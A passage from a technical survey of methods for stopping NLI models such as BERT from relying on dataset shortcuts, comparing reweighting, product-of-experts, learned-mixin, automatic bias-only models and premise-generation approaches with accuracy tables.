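Standard training loses 9.6 points to the Indicator code and 10.9 to the Excluder code, even though a model using only the code would get 80% on Indicator and just 48.5% on Excluder. An Excluder code is still strong evidence, making one label about 16 times less likely than either of the others, while an Indicator code makes one label eight times more likely than either of the others. With random codes, a third of the Excluder test examples have a code that is evidence against the correct label.

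The share of lost accuracy that a method recovers is its gain over standard training divided by the gap between standard training and the ceiling. For the bias product on Indicator, this is (76.27 − 69.36) / (78.94 − 69.36), or 72%.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 63% | 21% | 42% |
| Bias product | 72% | 85% | 55% |
| Learned-mixin | 72% | 90% | 80% |
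| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 77% | 90% | 80% |

None of the methods reaches the ceiling, and continued use of the code explains only part of the shortfall. With the entropy penalty, accuracy on Indicator is nearly the same whether the codes work (77.65%) or not (76.77%), so the model hardly relies on the code any more, but it is still two points below the ceiling. Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model may be short of data, as in DRiFt, because it learns little from examples that the bias-only model gets right. They would prefer a method that makes the model solve those examples by other means, but suspect that this would require controlling how the model reaches each answer.

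### Why reweighting fails on Excluder

On 97% of Excluder examples, the code names a wrong label and the bias-only model gives the right one a probability of 0.485, so each of these examples gets a weight of 0.515. The remaining 3% each get 0.97, less than twice as much. Of 1,000 training examples, the 30 whose code names the right label have a total weight of 29, and the other 970 have a total of 500. Reweighting therefore raises the share of the data in which the code names the right label from 3% to only 5.5%. That share would have to be 33% for the code to carry no information about the label.

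The same calculation shows that even on Indicator, the code still carries information about the label after reweighting. The 800 examples with a correct code have a total weight of 160 and the other 200 have a total weight of 180, so the code matches the correct label for 47% of the weighted data.

The bias product does better on Excluder because it treats each label separately. Suppose the main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third on a typical example. Standard training then pushes the scores of both wrong labels down by 0.33. Reweighting halves both pushes, so the model still learns to reject the label the code names, only more slowly. Under the bias product, the push against the named label is just 0.03, because the bias-only model already gives that label a low probability, while the push against the other wrong label is 0.485.

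Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the shortcut. That is true, but Excluder does contain examples that contradict the pattern, and a different formula would use them better. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019), Zhang, Bai and colleagues had already proposed weights with a probability in the denominator. They were studying Quora question pairs, where the number of times a question occurs in the dataset helps predict whether a pair is a duplicate. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how the pairs were selected, their weights make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss on data where such features are unrelated to the label.

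When the labels are equally common, the weight is 1/b_y. On Excluder this gives the 30 examples a total weight of 30/0.03 = 1,000 and the 970 a total weight of 970/0.485 = 2,000, so the code matches the right label for exactly a third of the weighted data. But a third of the total weight then rests on 3% of the examples, which makes training noisier. Xiong and colleagues tried inverse weights on fact verification with BERT and a claim-only model. Accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose from 56.5% to 60.8%, slightly below the 62.0% they got with a product of experts.

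Another option is to learn the weights during training. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, trained a small network to choose weights that make the main model's loss as large as possible, while training the main model to reduce it. This gives more weight to examples that are currently hard for the main model. They added 1 to every weight so that easy examples still counted, because accuracy on ordinary data fell considerably more without this. On MNLI with a label code before the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on examples with random codes fell as the shortcut got stronger, but far less steeply than under standard training. Their code named the right label, as Indicator does, so the experiment doesn't show how learned weights would handle an Excluder code.

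### Why the bias product fails on Dependent

The Dependent version deliberately breaks the independence assumption. The flag belongs to "everything else" because the bias-only model doesn't see it. But even when the label is known, the flag gives information about the code. If the flag is 0, the code probably matches the label, and if it is 1, the code could be anything. Replacing P(x_b | y, x_r) with P(x_b | y) is therefore wrong.

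A general result from Xiong and colleagues makes it possible to work out what happens instead. Under a product of experts, the main model that minimises the training loss satisfies

p_k ∝ P(k | x) / b_k,

where P(k | x) is the true probability of label k given the whole input. In words, the main model learns the best possible prediction divided by the bias-only model's. This removes the shortcut only if the bias-only model's contribution is the right one for that example.

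When the flag is 1, the code is random, so the best possible prediction depends only on the sentences. The bias-only model still assigns 79% probability to the label named by the code and about 10.7% to each of the others, and the main model has to cancel this out to keep the combined prediction correct. If the sentences gave no information, the main model would assign only 6% to the named label. If the sentences justified 90% for the true label and 5% for each of the others, the main model would assign 19% to the named label on average.

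Clark and colleagues found this pattern in their trained model. When the flag was 1, the model gave the named label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% expected from a model that ignored the code. It had learned to subtract the shortcut, which causes mistakes when the code happens to name the right label and the sentences leave some doubt. For example, if the sentences give the right label a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.15 each, dividing by the bias-only model's probabilities ranks the right label below both wrong ones. The cut-off for the right label is 0.79, the same probability that the bias-only model gives the label named by the code.

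The opposite error occurs when the flag is 0. The code is then right 90% of the time, but the bias-only model accounts for only 79%, so training pushes the main model to learn the rest. If the sentences were uninformative, the main model would give the label named by the code a probability of 55%. The bias product thus produces a main model that follows the code when the flag is 0 and avoids it otherwise, which fits the 13-point gap between its two accuracies on Dependent. Switching to inverse weights wouldn't help, because Xiong and colleagues show that they lead to the same optimal main model.

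Learned-mixin can handle this case because its gate, g, depends on the whole input, including the flag. In the trained model, g was 0.00 when the flag was 1 and averaged 1.91 when it was 0. The model had learned to switch off the bias-only model where the code was worthless, and there it gave the named label an average of 34.5%, close to the neutral 33%. Where the code was useful, the gate made the bias-only model more confident. A g of about 1.45 would have raised the bias-only model's 79% to the correct 90%, but 1.91 raises it to about 96%. The penalty made almost no difference here, because g would not have gone to zero everywhere without it.

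### A penalty tuned on the test set

The gate did collapse on harder tasks. Clark and colleagues also tried their methods on SQuAD, a dataset where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The test passages had an extra sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Without the penalty, g averaged 0.13 and the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, was 42.3, about the same as with standard training. With the penalty, g averaged 5.16 and F1 rose to 51.8, but F1 on ordinary passages fell from 80.4 to 75.9.

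They chose the penalty strength, λ, using results on the out-of-distribution test sets, because none of their datasets came with a suitable development set. They call this an important caveat. Their values range from 0.005 for Excluder and Dependent to 2.0 for SQuAD, so there is no obvious default for a new dataset. The penalty improves accuracy with random codes by at most half a point on the three MNLI versions, so the caveat matters little there. It matters much more for the SQuAD result, where nearly all of learned-mixin's gain depends on the penalty.

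Choosing settings on the test set can also favour a model that has only learned how the test differs from training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows this on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images that Clark and colleagues also used. Its makers split the questions so that answers common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. One program ignored the image and the details of the question, and guessed answers in inverse proportion to their training frequency. It got 83% of yes/no questions right, more than any published method in the comparison.

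Results by question type cast doubt on what the entropy penalty achieves there. The penalty raised learned-mixin's accuracy from 14.6% to 31.1% on questions that ask for a number, but the inverse guesser scored 49% on them. On questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, which are much harder to answer by such guessing, accuracy rose only from 45.6% to 47.0%. With random codes in MNLI, a model gains no such advantage from reversing the shortcut, so the results on the three inserted tokens are easier to trust.

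Later researchers dealt with the missing development data in different ways. *Mind the Trade-off*, which compared debiasing methods on natural shortcuts in 2020, kept the default penalty because there was nothing to tune it on. *Think Twice* (2023), on question answering, again found that the penalty made a significant difference. It chose a value based on performance on one out-of-distribution dataset and used it throughout. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer set aside out-of-distribution examples for tuning and used a single setting for every task. They acknowledge that even this leaks some information about the test distribution into training.

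Other debiasing methods share this problem with the entropy penalty. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) tested several methods on images and changed the data used to choose their settings. On celebrity photographs, accuracy on the group that contradicted the shortcut varied widely with that choice, and giving rare groups more weight was among the most sensitive methods.

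### A bias-only model that knows the shortcut

The MNLI experiment is also limited because Clark et al. gave the bias-only model only the token they had inserted, so subtracting its predictions could not remove anything the main model needed. He et al. gave their bias-only model the whole hypothesis, which is a harder and more realistic test.

In the Dependent setting, the bias-only model loses part of this advantage because it cannot see the flag. If it could see both tokens, it would give the named label a probability of 90% under one flag and 33% under the other. Given the label, the two tokens together are independent of the sentences, so the derivation of the bias product would hold again. The failure on Dependent therefore comes from an incomplete description of the shortcut. This failure is likely to be common with natural shortcuts, because researchers seldom know everything that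 makes a clue more or less reliable.

Learned-mixin filled in the missing part for a single flag, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general. Xiong and colleagues point out that their result about the optimal main model doesn't cover it, because the gate can change during training. It can also greatly reduce accuracy when the bias-only model receives more than a code. *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (2020) applied it to a recurrent network trained on SNLI, with a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 79.6% to 56.4%, and to 55.0% with the entropy penalty, while accuracy on other datasets rose by less than two points.

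Debiasing lowers ordinary accuracy less with BERT. When Xiong and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model on MNLI, learned-mixin with the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.2% to 80.5% and raised accuracy on a hard subset from 76.8% to 80.0%. The plain product of experts reached 79.4% on the same subset and kept ordinary accuracy at 83.2%. The gate that recovered so much on Dependent added only 0.6 points on the hard subset here and lowered ordinary accuracy by another 2.7 points.

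## Finding an inserted shortcut without being told what it is

Most of the bias-only models described so far depended on a hint, either the inserted token itself or the hypothesis that contained it. Researchers have no such hint for a dataset that nobody has analysed, so Utama and colleagues tried to build the bias-only model automatically. They reasoned that a large pretrained model picks up surface clues before it learns the task, so a barely trained copy should rely mostly on shortcuts. They first tested this on an inserted code.

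### How early the code takes over

They put their number code on 30% of MNLI training examples and made it correct in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of those. They trained BERT on each version and tested it repeatedly during training on ordinary examples, the same examples with a correct code added to each, and a reversed test.

The learning curves show that, in all four versions, accuracy with correct codes rose to about 100% and accuracy on the reversed test dropped to almost zero within roughly the first 10,000 of the 392,000 training examples. At that point BERT relied almost entirely on the code wherever there was one, especially with the 90% code.

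Much of the effect then wore off. The appendix gives the accuracies at the end of training:

| Code correct in training | No code | Correct codes | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.6% | 97.1% | 61.7% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 95.3% | 70.4% |
| 70% | 83.9% | 92.8% | 75.5% |
| 60% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

The recovery is probably due to the 70% of training examples that have no code. BERT can get those right only by using the sentences themselves, and what it learns from them also helps when a code is misleading. But with the 90% code, accuracy is still 35 points lower when the code is wrong than when it is right. Clean accuracy barely reflects this gap, as it differs by only half a point between the strongest and weakest codes.

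Even the 60% code is worth using, because the label it indicates is three times as likely as either of the others if the wrong codes are evenly divided.

### Turning an early model into a bias-only model

After one pass over 5,000 examples, a BERT model scored 93% with correct codes, 5% on the reversed test and 40% on ordinary examples. It followed the code but gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4. Debiasing losses have little effect when the probabilities are this low. Example reweighting, for instance, would give an example with a correct code a weight of about 0.6 and one with a misleading code about 0.7.

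Training for three passes over 2,000 examples worked better. This model scored 98% with correct codes and 8% on the reversed test, and its predictions were confident. It also scored 61% on ordinary examples, which have no code, so it had learned other things. Some would be natural shortcuts, and others may be real inference.

The resulting method has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the main model on a small random sample of the data for several passes.
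2. Have this copy predict the labels of the training examples it hasn't seen. If it is confident and right, treat the example as one that a shortcut probably gives away.
3. Train a fresh main model with a known debiasing loss, using the copy as the bias-only model. Utama and colleagues tried example reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation, which softens the training targets for suspect examples.

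They chose the sample size and the number of passes from the training data alone, which avoids the tuning problem that Clark and colleagues had with their entropy penalty. The copy had to get 60% to 70% of unseen examples right and make more than 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. MNLI needed 2,000 examples and three passes, and the Quora question pairs needed 500 examples and four passes.

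These criteria are designed to select an overconfident model. As with the label word in SNLI, an overconfident bias-only model in a product of experts can train the main model to avoid the label that the code indicates, which would raise the main model's score on a reversed test.

Utama and colleagues' experiment shows that BERT learns the inserted code early and that a copy trained on a small sample relies on it. They never ran their debiasing method on the inserted code, so the paper doesn't show whether debiasing would stop the main model from using it. The accuracies in the appendix are all for standard training, and all the debiasing results are for natural shortcuts.

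### Letting the easy examples back in

A bias-only model that catches several shortcuts at once marks many examples as suspect, and the main model then learns less from ordinary data. To limit this loss, Utama and colleagues weaken the bias-only model gradually during training, which they call annealing. At step t out of T, they replace its probability b_j for label j with

b_j^α / Σ_k b_k^α, where α = 1 − t(1 − a)/T.

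The exponent α starts at 1 and falls linearly to a final value, a, of 0.8. Once α reaches 0.8, a prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 becomes about 0.835, 0.083 and 0.083. Under example reweighting, if the first label is correct, the example's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.165. The exponent has the same effect as the gate in learned-mixin, but it follows a fixed schedule and is the same for every example.

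The table gives accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, then on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut. Standard training scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS. The second column shows published results for bias-only models that researchers designed to capture word overlap.

| Debiasing loss | Shortcut known | Found automatically | Automatic, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 83.5 / 69.2 | 81.4 / 68.6 | 82.3 / 69.7 |
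| Product of experts | 82.9 / 67.9 | 80.7 / 68.5 | 81.9 / 66.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.5 / 69.1 | 83.9 / 67.7 | 84.3 / 67.1 |

On HANS, the automatic method came within 1.4 points of the methods that were given the shortcut, and with a product of experts it did slightly better. But it lost more accuracy on ordinary examples. With a product of experts, the loss was 3.8 points instead of 1.6. Annealing recovered 0.4 to 1.2 points on MNLI but improved HANS accuracy only with example reweighting.

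The trade-off was more severe on the Quora question pairs. Example reweighting raised the F1 score for non-paraphrases in PAWS, where the two sentences share their words, from 17.6 to 69.9, but lowered the F1 score for paraphrases in ordinary Quora data from 87.9 to 75.7.

Utama and colleagues also tested values of *a* below 0.8 on these data. PAWS scores fell steadily as *a* decreased. The compromise was still reasonable at 0.6, but at 0, where the loss ends up equivalent to standard training, the score returned to its baseline. So a model can also pick up a shortcut late in training, once the easy examples regain weight in the loss. They didn't repeat this test on MNLI.

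To see whether a method that doesn't target one shortcut helps more widely, Utama and colleagues took the MNLI models trained with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other NLI datasets. The model debiased against word overlap gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two of them and lost about half a point on each of the others. The automatic version improved on all four, by 1.1 points on average, but most of that came from a 3-point gain on SICK. The other three gains were half a point or less.

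Training on a small sample seems to make models rely on shortcuts fairly consistently. Ten copies trained on different samples scored 72% to 77% on MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right and 48% to 50% on those it gets wrong. Splitting the examples by word overlap gave a similar gap. One further run learned nothing and guessed at random, which is easy to notice and fix. The accuracy of about 50% on the hard examples is still far above the 8% on the reversed test, so these copies either relied on natural shortcuts much less completely than on the inserted code or had learned enough about the task to make up for them.

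### A small model in place of a small sample

*Learning from others' mistakes* limits the size of the bias-only model instead of its data. The method trains a version of BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, on the full training set, then freezes it and uses it in a product of experts. This assumes that such a small model can learn little except shortcuts. The small model scores 67% on MNLI. The researchers categorized 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% entailment for sentences with at least five words in common.

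Unlike Utama and colleagues, these researchers debiased a model against an inserted code. In their experiment with number codes, the product of experts beat standard training. It used this small model, which found the code without being given a description of it. This is direct evidence that automatic debiasing can reduce reliance on an inserted code in text.

*Learning from others' mistakes* describes the test codes as random, yet reports that the small model's accuracy fell to 0% when the code was right on 90% of training examples. A model that followed random codes would score 33%. It would score 0% only if the codes always named the wrong label, in which case some of the main model's advantage could come from avoiding the label that the code names.

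The method also depends on the small model being weak enough. With a bias-only model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the HANS examples where word overlap misleads and 3% on those where it gives the right answer. The main model still relied on word overlap, but treated it as evidence against entailment.

### Training the small and the large model together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer also tried freezing a small model, but this always led to poor performance, sometimes close to chance. They think their small models were strong enough to learn valid ways of doing the task, which the large model then avoided. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* instead trains both models at once. It adds 0.2 times the small model's own loss to the loss on the two models' combined prediction. The extra term encourages the small model to learn simple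 patterns, leaving the large model to learn whatever the small one can't.

The two models' features should be independent given the label, so that the large model doesn't also learn the simple patterns. Each model turns an example into a short list of numbers, and a separate classifier learns the best prediction from each list. Multiplying the two predictions is correct only if the lists don't repeat information. Suppose both lists contain only a code that names the correct label 90% of the time. Each classifier gives the named label a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05, so the product gives the named label 0.994. The average loss is then 0.58, compared with 0.39 if only one list contained the code, so training favours removing the duplicate.

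Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer tested this on shortcuts inserted into images of handwritten digits, not text. They coloured the images so that the colouring matched the label 90% of the time. In one version the colour filled the whole background, in another it filled only a corner patch, and in the third the clue was a pair of colours in separate stripes. The table gives accuracy with random colours. In the last column, the bias-only model was given the exact colouring the researchers had applied.

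| Inserted shortcut | Standard training | Mixed capacity ensemble | Shortcut known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 67.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| Corner patch | 58.5% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| Pair of colours | 88.8% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

The automatic method did slightly better than the informed one on two of the three shortcuts. It lost between 1 and 4 points when the colours still predicted the label, as expected of a debiased model.

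The gains were smaller on MNLI, where accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on the hard subset and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point. The independence constraint, which had added almost 5 points with the corner patch, added less than half a point on either test set. When the two models had the same capacity, the method often did worse than no debiasing.

### Using the main model's own lower layers

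Debiasing may not require a separate bias-only model. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attached a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers and trained it together with the rest of the model. They assume that shortcuts involve vocabulary and grammar, which the lower layers mainly encode.

The network's two parts, a small classifier and the main model, weight each other's examples. If the small classifier gives the correct label a probability b above 0.8, the main model gives the example a weight of 1 − b. If the main model gives the correct label a probability p below 0.5, the small classifier gives the example a weight of p, so it trains mainly on easy examples. The method also adds random noise to the words that the small classifier attends to most, so the layers above can't depend on them.

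HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.2%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.2%. Without the noise, HANS accuracy was 68.6%. Without the weights on the small classifier's examples, HANS accuracy was 64.6% and ordinary accuracy was 81.5%. One example shows why the weights matter. One sentence says a man's knees were bothering him, and the other says he was in tip-top condition. The pair contains no obvious clue to the contradiction, but the unweighted classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.77. With the weights, that probability fell to zero, so the main model could learn fully from the example.

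Ghaddar and colleagues did not test their method on an inserted code, such as a number in front of the hypothesis. Such a number should be easy to read from the third layer, so their method ought to catch it. They chose their settings using the out-of-distribution test sets and used one configuration for all three tasks.

### A separate model for each label

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that the usual three-way loss is a poor way to train a bias-only model. They found that a model trained to choose between all the labels learned shortcuts more slowly, and the real task sooner, than models that were each trained on one yes-or-no question. So they train a "bias expert" for each label, such as one that separates contradictions from everything else.

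An ordinary small model first estimates how easy each example is, using the probability q it gives to the correct label. Each label has its own expert, which weights examples with that label by q^0.2 and the others by (1 − q)^0.2. If q is 0.95, the weights are 0.99 and 0.55. Each expert therefore focuses on clues that point to its own label. The experts' combined prediction serves as the bias-only model in a product of experts.

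HANS accuracy reached 72.6%, and ordinary accuracy was 82.7%. Removing both changes to the bias-only model lowered HANS accuracy to 67.9%. The design assumes that a shortcut indicates a particular label, as "not" indicates contradiction. The design would probably work less well on a code that only rules out a label, like the Excluder code in Clark and colleagues' experiments, because the evidence is then in easy examples of the other labels, and the expert gives those examples less weight. Jeon and colleagues report no test on inserted codes.

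### Mixing in the exceptions

The methods above change how much an example counts or what the main model gains by predicting it. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, change the example's internal representation. A small model first divides the training set into examples it gets right, where they assume a shortcut works, and examples it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on one of the former, with representation z₁, the method picks at random one of the latter that has the same label, with representation z₂, and uses

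z = (1 − λ) z₁ + λ z₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. With an inserted code, this would mix a contradiction whose code says "contradiction" with one whose code names another label. The correct answer stays the same, but the code becomes a less reliable guide to it.

On MNLI, this method gave 84.6% accuracy on ordinary examples and 75.6% on HANS, compared with 84.9% and 62.4% for standard training. The choice of small model hardly mattered, as HANS accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% whether that model was tiny, large or briefly trained, or was replaced by the main model's own early mistakes. However, the method needs to mix in examples that contradict the shortcut, and there are none if the inserted code always matches the correct label.

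Wrongly labelled examples can mislead any method that learns from a weak model's mistakes, because the weak model gets those examples wrong too. When Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples incorrect labels, their method scored 63.9% on HANS, while the other debiasing methods they tried scored below 38%. But the score for standard training on ordinary MNLI examples also fell to 41.8%, a far larger drop than expected from so few wrong labels, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on these figures.

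The table sets the automatic methods side by side, with standard training in the same paper before the arrow.

| Method | Source of the bias-only signal | Ordinary MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample, reweighting, annealed | Copy trained on 2,000 examples | 84.5 → 82.3 | 61.5 → 69.7 |
| Mixed capacity ensemble | Smaller model, trained jointly | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |
| Weak learner, with some ordinary loss added | Frozen model with 4 million parameters | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
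| Self-debiasing | Classifier on the third layer | 84.5 → 83.2 | 62.4 → 71.2 |
| Bias experts | One small model per label | 84.5 → 82.7 | 62.4 → 72.6 |
| Interpolated learning | Mistakes of a small model | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 |

The later methods score higher on HANS, but some of the differences are no larger than those between two runs of the same method. When Korakakis and colleagues reran the weak learner, it scored 71.8%, almost 4 points above the original paper's figure. These scores don't measure how a method would handle an inserted code. The only evidence on that comes from the coloured digits and the weak learner's experiment on MNLI.

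### Is the shortcut always learned first?

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that a method that isn't told what the shortcut is must assume something about it, usually that shortcuts are easy to learn or that models learn them early. The evidence for this assumption has always been conditional. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that networks come to rely on a misleading feature only when it is easier to learn than the task, and that they do so mostly early in training.

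*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts the condition into a formula for a simplified network. The network learns the shortcut faster at the start if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and of the real feature in the input, and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. At α = 0.9 the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the real feature, and at α = 0.6 more than five times as strong.

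*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that, in a two-layer network, a shortcut with little noise dominates the output early in training and can be identified then from the output alone. An inserted code easily meets this condition because it is the same token in the same place every time, whereas the evidence for entailment looks different in every pair of sentences. The learning curves that Utama and colleagues measured therefore match what this theory would predict for a code, but they can't show that a model would also learn a vaguer shortcut first.

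*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls faster learning of the shortcut a "highly nontrivial" condition that still lacks theoretical justification. Its main theorem covers a task in which the label depends on a combination of inputs and the shortcut is simpler than that combination. In this task, the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

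Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested the assumption by varying how hard the shortcut is to learn. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label is a function of some positions. The shortcut is a function of different positions and agrees with the label at a rate they choose. In some experiments both are "staircase" functions, which depend on the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Learning the short products makes the longer ones easier to learn, which Qiu and colleagues consider closer to how networks learn from real data.

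With staircase functions, the networks learned the shortcut and the real feature at the same time. A model from early in training has therefore already learned part of the task, and a method that treats its correct answers as signs of a shortcut will make the main model less likely to learn that part. Qiu and colleagues list the methods of Nam and colleagues and of Utama and colleagues among those that depend on a clean separation between the two features, and give a counterexample in which such methods fail completely.

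They also found that a shortcut almost as complex as the real feature can considerably slow down learning of the real feature. That is a problem for mixed capacity ensembles, whose inventors expect complex shortcuts to cause less trouble because models are less prone to learn them. The inventors' own experiments with digits offer some support for that view, since models trained in the standard way lost far less accuracy when the shortcut was a pair of colours than when it was a coloured background. But the task with pairs also had fewer labels, so the comparison isn't exact.

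The automatic methods also fail when the task is easy, because the bias-only model learns the task along with the shortcut, and training then gives the main model little reward for learning the task. Much the same happened with the weak learner of 41 million parameters. Utama and colleagues guard against this by requiring a bias-only model with only 60% to 70% accuracy, but that range suits their three tasks and may not suit others. On an easy task, even a model that ignored every shortcut could exceed 70% after a few hundred examples.

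A shortcut can also be easy to learn but rare. In a random sample of 2,000 examples, a code on 30% of the data appears about 600 times, while a code on 0.1% appears about twice. That is probably too seldom for the copy to learn it, and nothing would then discourage the main model from using the code when it trains on the full dataset.

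## Models that must predict the premise

The methods described so far train a model to predict the label and change the training so that a shortcut helps less. Another approach trains the model to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. A shortcut that reveals the label is then of little use, because the model already has the label.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, illustrated this with a toy task. Each premise is the letter a or b, and it entails the hypothesis if the two start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends in c. The test data have no c.

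| Premise | Hypothesis in training | Hypothesis in test | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ac | a | Yes |
| b | bc | b | Yes |
| a | b | b | No |
| b | a | a | No |

A model that predicts the label from both strings can fit the training data perfectly by checking for c. On the test data it then always answers "no" and scores 50%. If the model instead has to predict the premise from the hypothesis "ac" and the label "yes", the c indicates only that the pair is entailed, and entailed pairs have the premise a as often as b. The model has to use the first letter of the hypothesis to beat chance.

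A model could also use the c instead of the label, because the two always agree in training. It would predict a from "ac" and b from "bc", and the opposite letter whenever there is no c. It would get every training premise right, but its predictions would be the same whichever label it received, so it would be useless for choosing between labels.

### Subtracting what the hypothesis gives away

A real premise can be any sentence, which makes its probability hard to estimate. Belinkov and colleagues therefore rewrote the objective in terms of an ordinary label classifier. For premise P, hypothesis H and label y, Bayes' rule gives

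log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H).

They treated the middle term, which doesn't involve the label, as a constant. The remaining terms reward the model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalise it for what the hypothesis alone reveals about the label. They tried two ways of estimating the penalty.

Method 1 adds a hypothesis-only classifier that shares the main model's hypothesis encoder, the part that turns the hypothesis into a list of numbers. The main model maximises

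log p(y | P, H) − α · log p(y | H),

while the added classifier learns to predict the label as well as it can. During training, the gradient from the added classifier changes sign before it reaches the encoder. The classifier gets better at finding clues, and the encoder changes to hide them. This is adversarial training, and the added classifier is called an adversary. A product of experts, by contrast, leaves the clue in the encoder's output and removes the main model's incentive to use it.

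Method 2 has no separate classifier. For a fraction α of the training examples, it replaces the premise with one from another example, keeps the label, and penalises the main model for predicting that label. If the model predicts the label despite an irrelevant premise, it must be using the hypothesis.

Belinkov and colleagues' derivation of Method 2 replaces the logarithm of an average over premises with an average of logarithms. They present the result as a lower bound on the penalty term, −log p(y | H), but it is actually an upper bound. If two equally likely premises give the label y probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the exact term is −log 0.5, or 0.69, while the substitute is 1.20. Increasing an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the true objective increases.

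On the toy data, both methods could reach 100% on the test, but only with a strong reversed gradient. Method 1 stayed at 50% when the reversed gradient was weak, and scored 100% at every value of α when that gradient was scaled by 3.5 or more. Hiding the c does not hurt accuracy here, because the first letter of the hypothesis does not predict the label by itself. Method 2 needed a stronger reversed gradient than Method 1 and failed when too many premises were random.

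For the experiments on real data, they trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. Method 1 beat standard training on nine of them, mostly by less than two points, and scored 1.1 points lower on SNLI on average. Method 2 beat standard training on only five, though by up to 31 points, and scored 11 points lower on SNLI on average. They chose the settings separately for each test set, using its development data, which somewhat inflates these results.

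Removing hypothesis clues should help most on SNLI's hard subset, but accuracy there fell from 68.0% to 66.3% with Method 1 and to 55.6% with Method 2. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the subset may still contain clues. A companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019), also mentions that the encoder may have lost useful information about the hypothesis.

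A single adversary may be too weak. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained up to 20 at once and averaged their losses. A new classifier could then recover the label from the finished hypothesis encoder 53% of the time, compared with 62% after training against one adversary. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on the hard subset and 0.8 on ordinary SNLI. A product of experts raised accuracy on the hard subset by 4.2 points but lowered it on ordinary SNLI by 3.9.

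Across 13 datasets, the 20 adversaries gained 2.5 points on average. About four-fifths of the total gain came from two datasets that each improved by over 12 points, while the other 11 improved by only 0.6 on average. Gains on distant datasets are also hard to reproduce. On SICK, Belinkov and colleagues reported 25.6% for standard training and large improvements from both stronger versions of Method 1 and Method 2. Stacey and colleagues got 50.6% from standard training with the same kind of model, and adversaries changed that by less than half a point.

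### Turning a premise model into a classifier

Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov trained the model that the earlier work had only approximated. It reads a label token followed by the hypothesis and learns to generate the premise word by word. To classify a pair, Asael and colleagues run it three times, once with each label, and compare the probabilities it gives to the actual premise. Bayes' rule turns these into probabilities for the labels:

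p(y | P, H) = p(P | y, H) · p(y | H) / Σ_k p(P | k, H) · p(k | H).

The term p(y | H), called the prior, is the probability of the label y given only the hypothesis H. This term contains all of the hypothesis-only shortcut, and the researcher can choose its value. Asael and colleagues set it to one third for every label.

Suppose the log-probability of the premise is −40 under entailment, −41 under neutral and −43 under contradiction. With the uniform prior, the labels get probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Now suppose the hypothesis starts with a code for contradiction that is right 93% of the time. With a prior that reflects this, contradiction rises to about 0.50 and entailment falls to 0.36, so the code changes the answer from entailment to contradiction, which the uniform prior prevents.

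Asael and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is unbiased in a particular sense. Averaging its predictions over all possible premises for a given hypothesis gives

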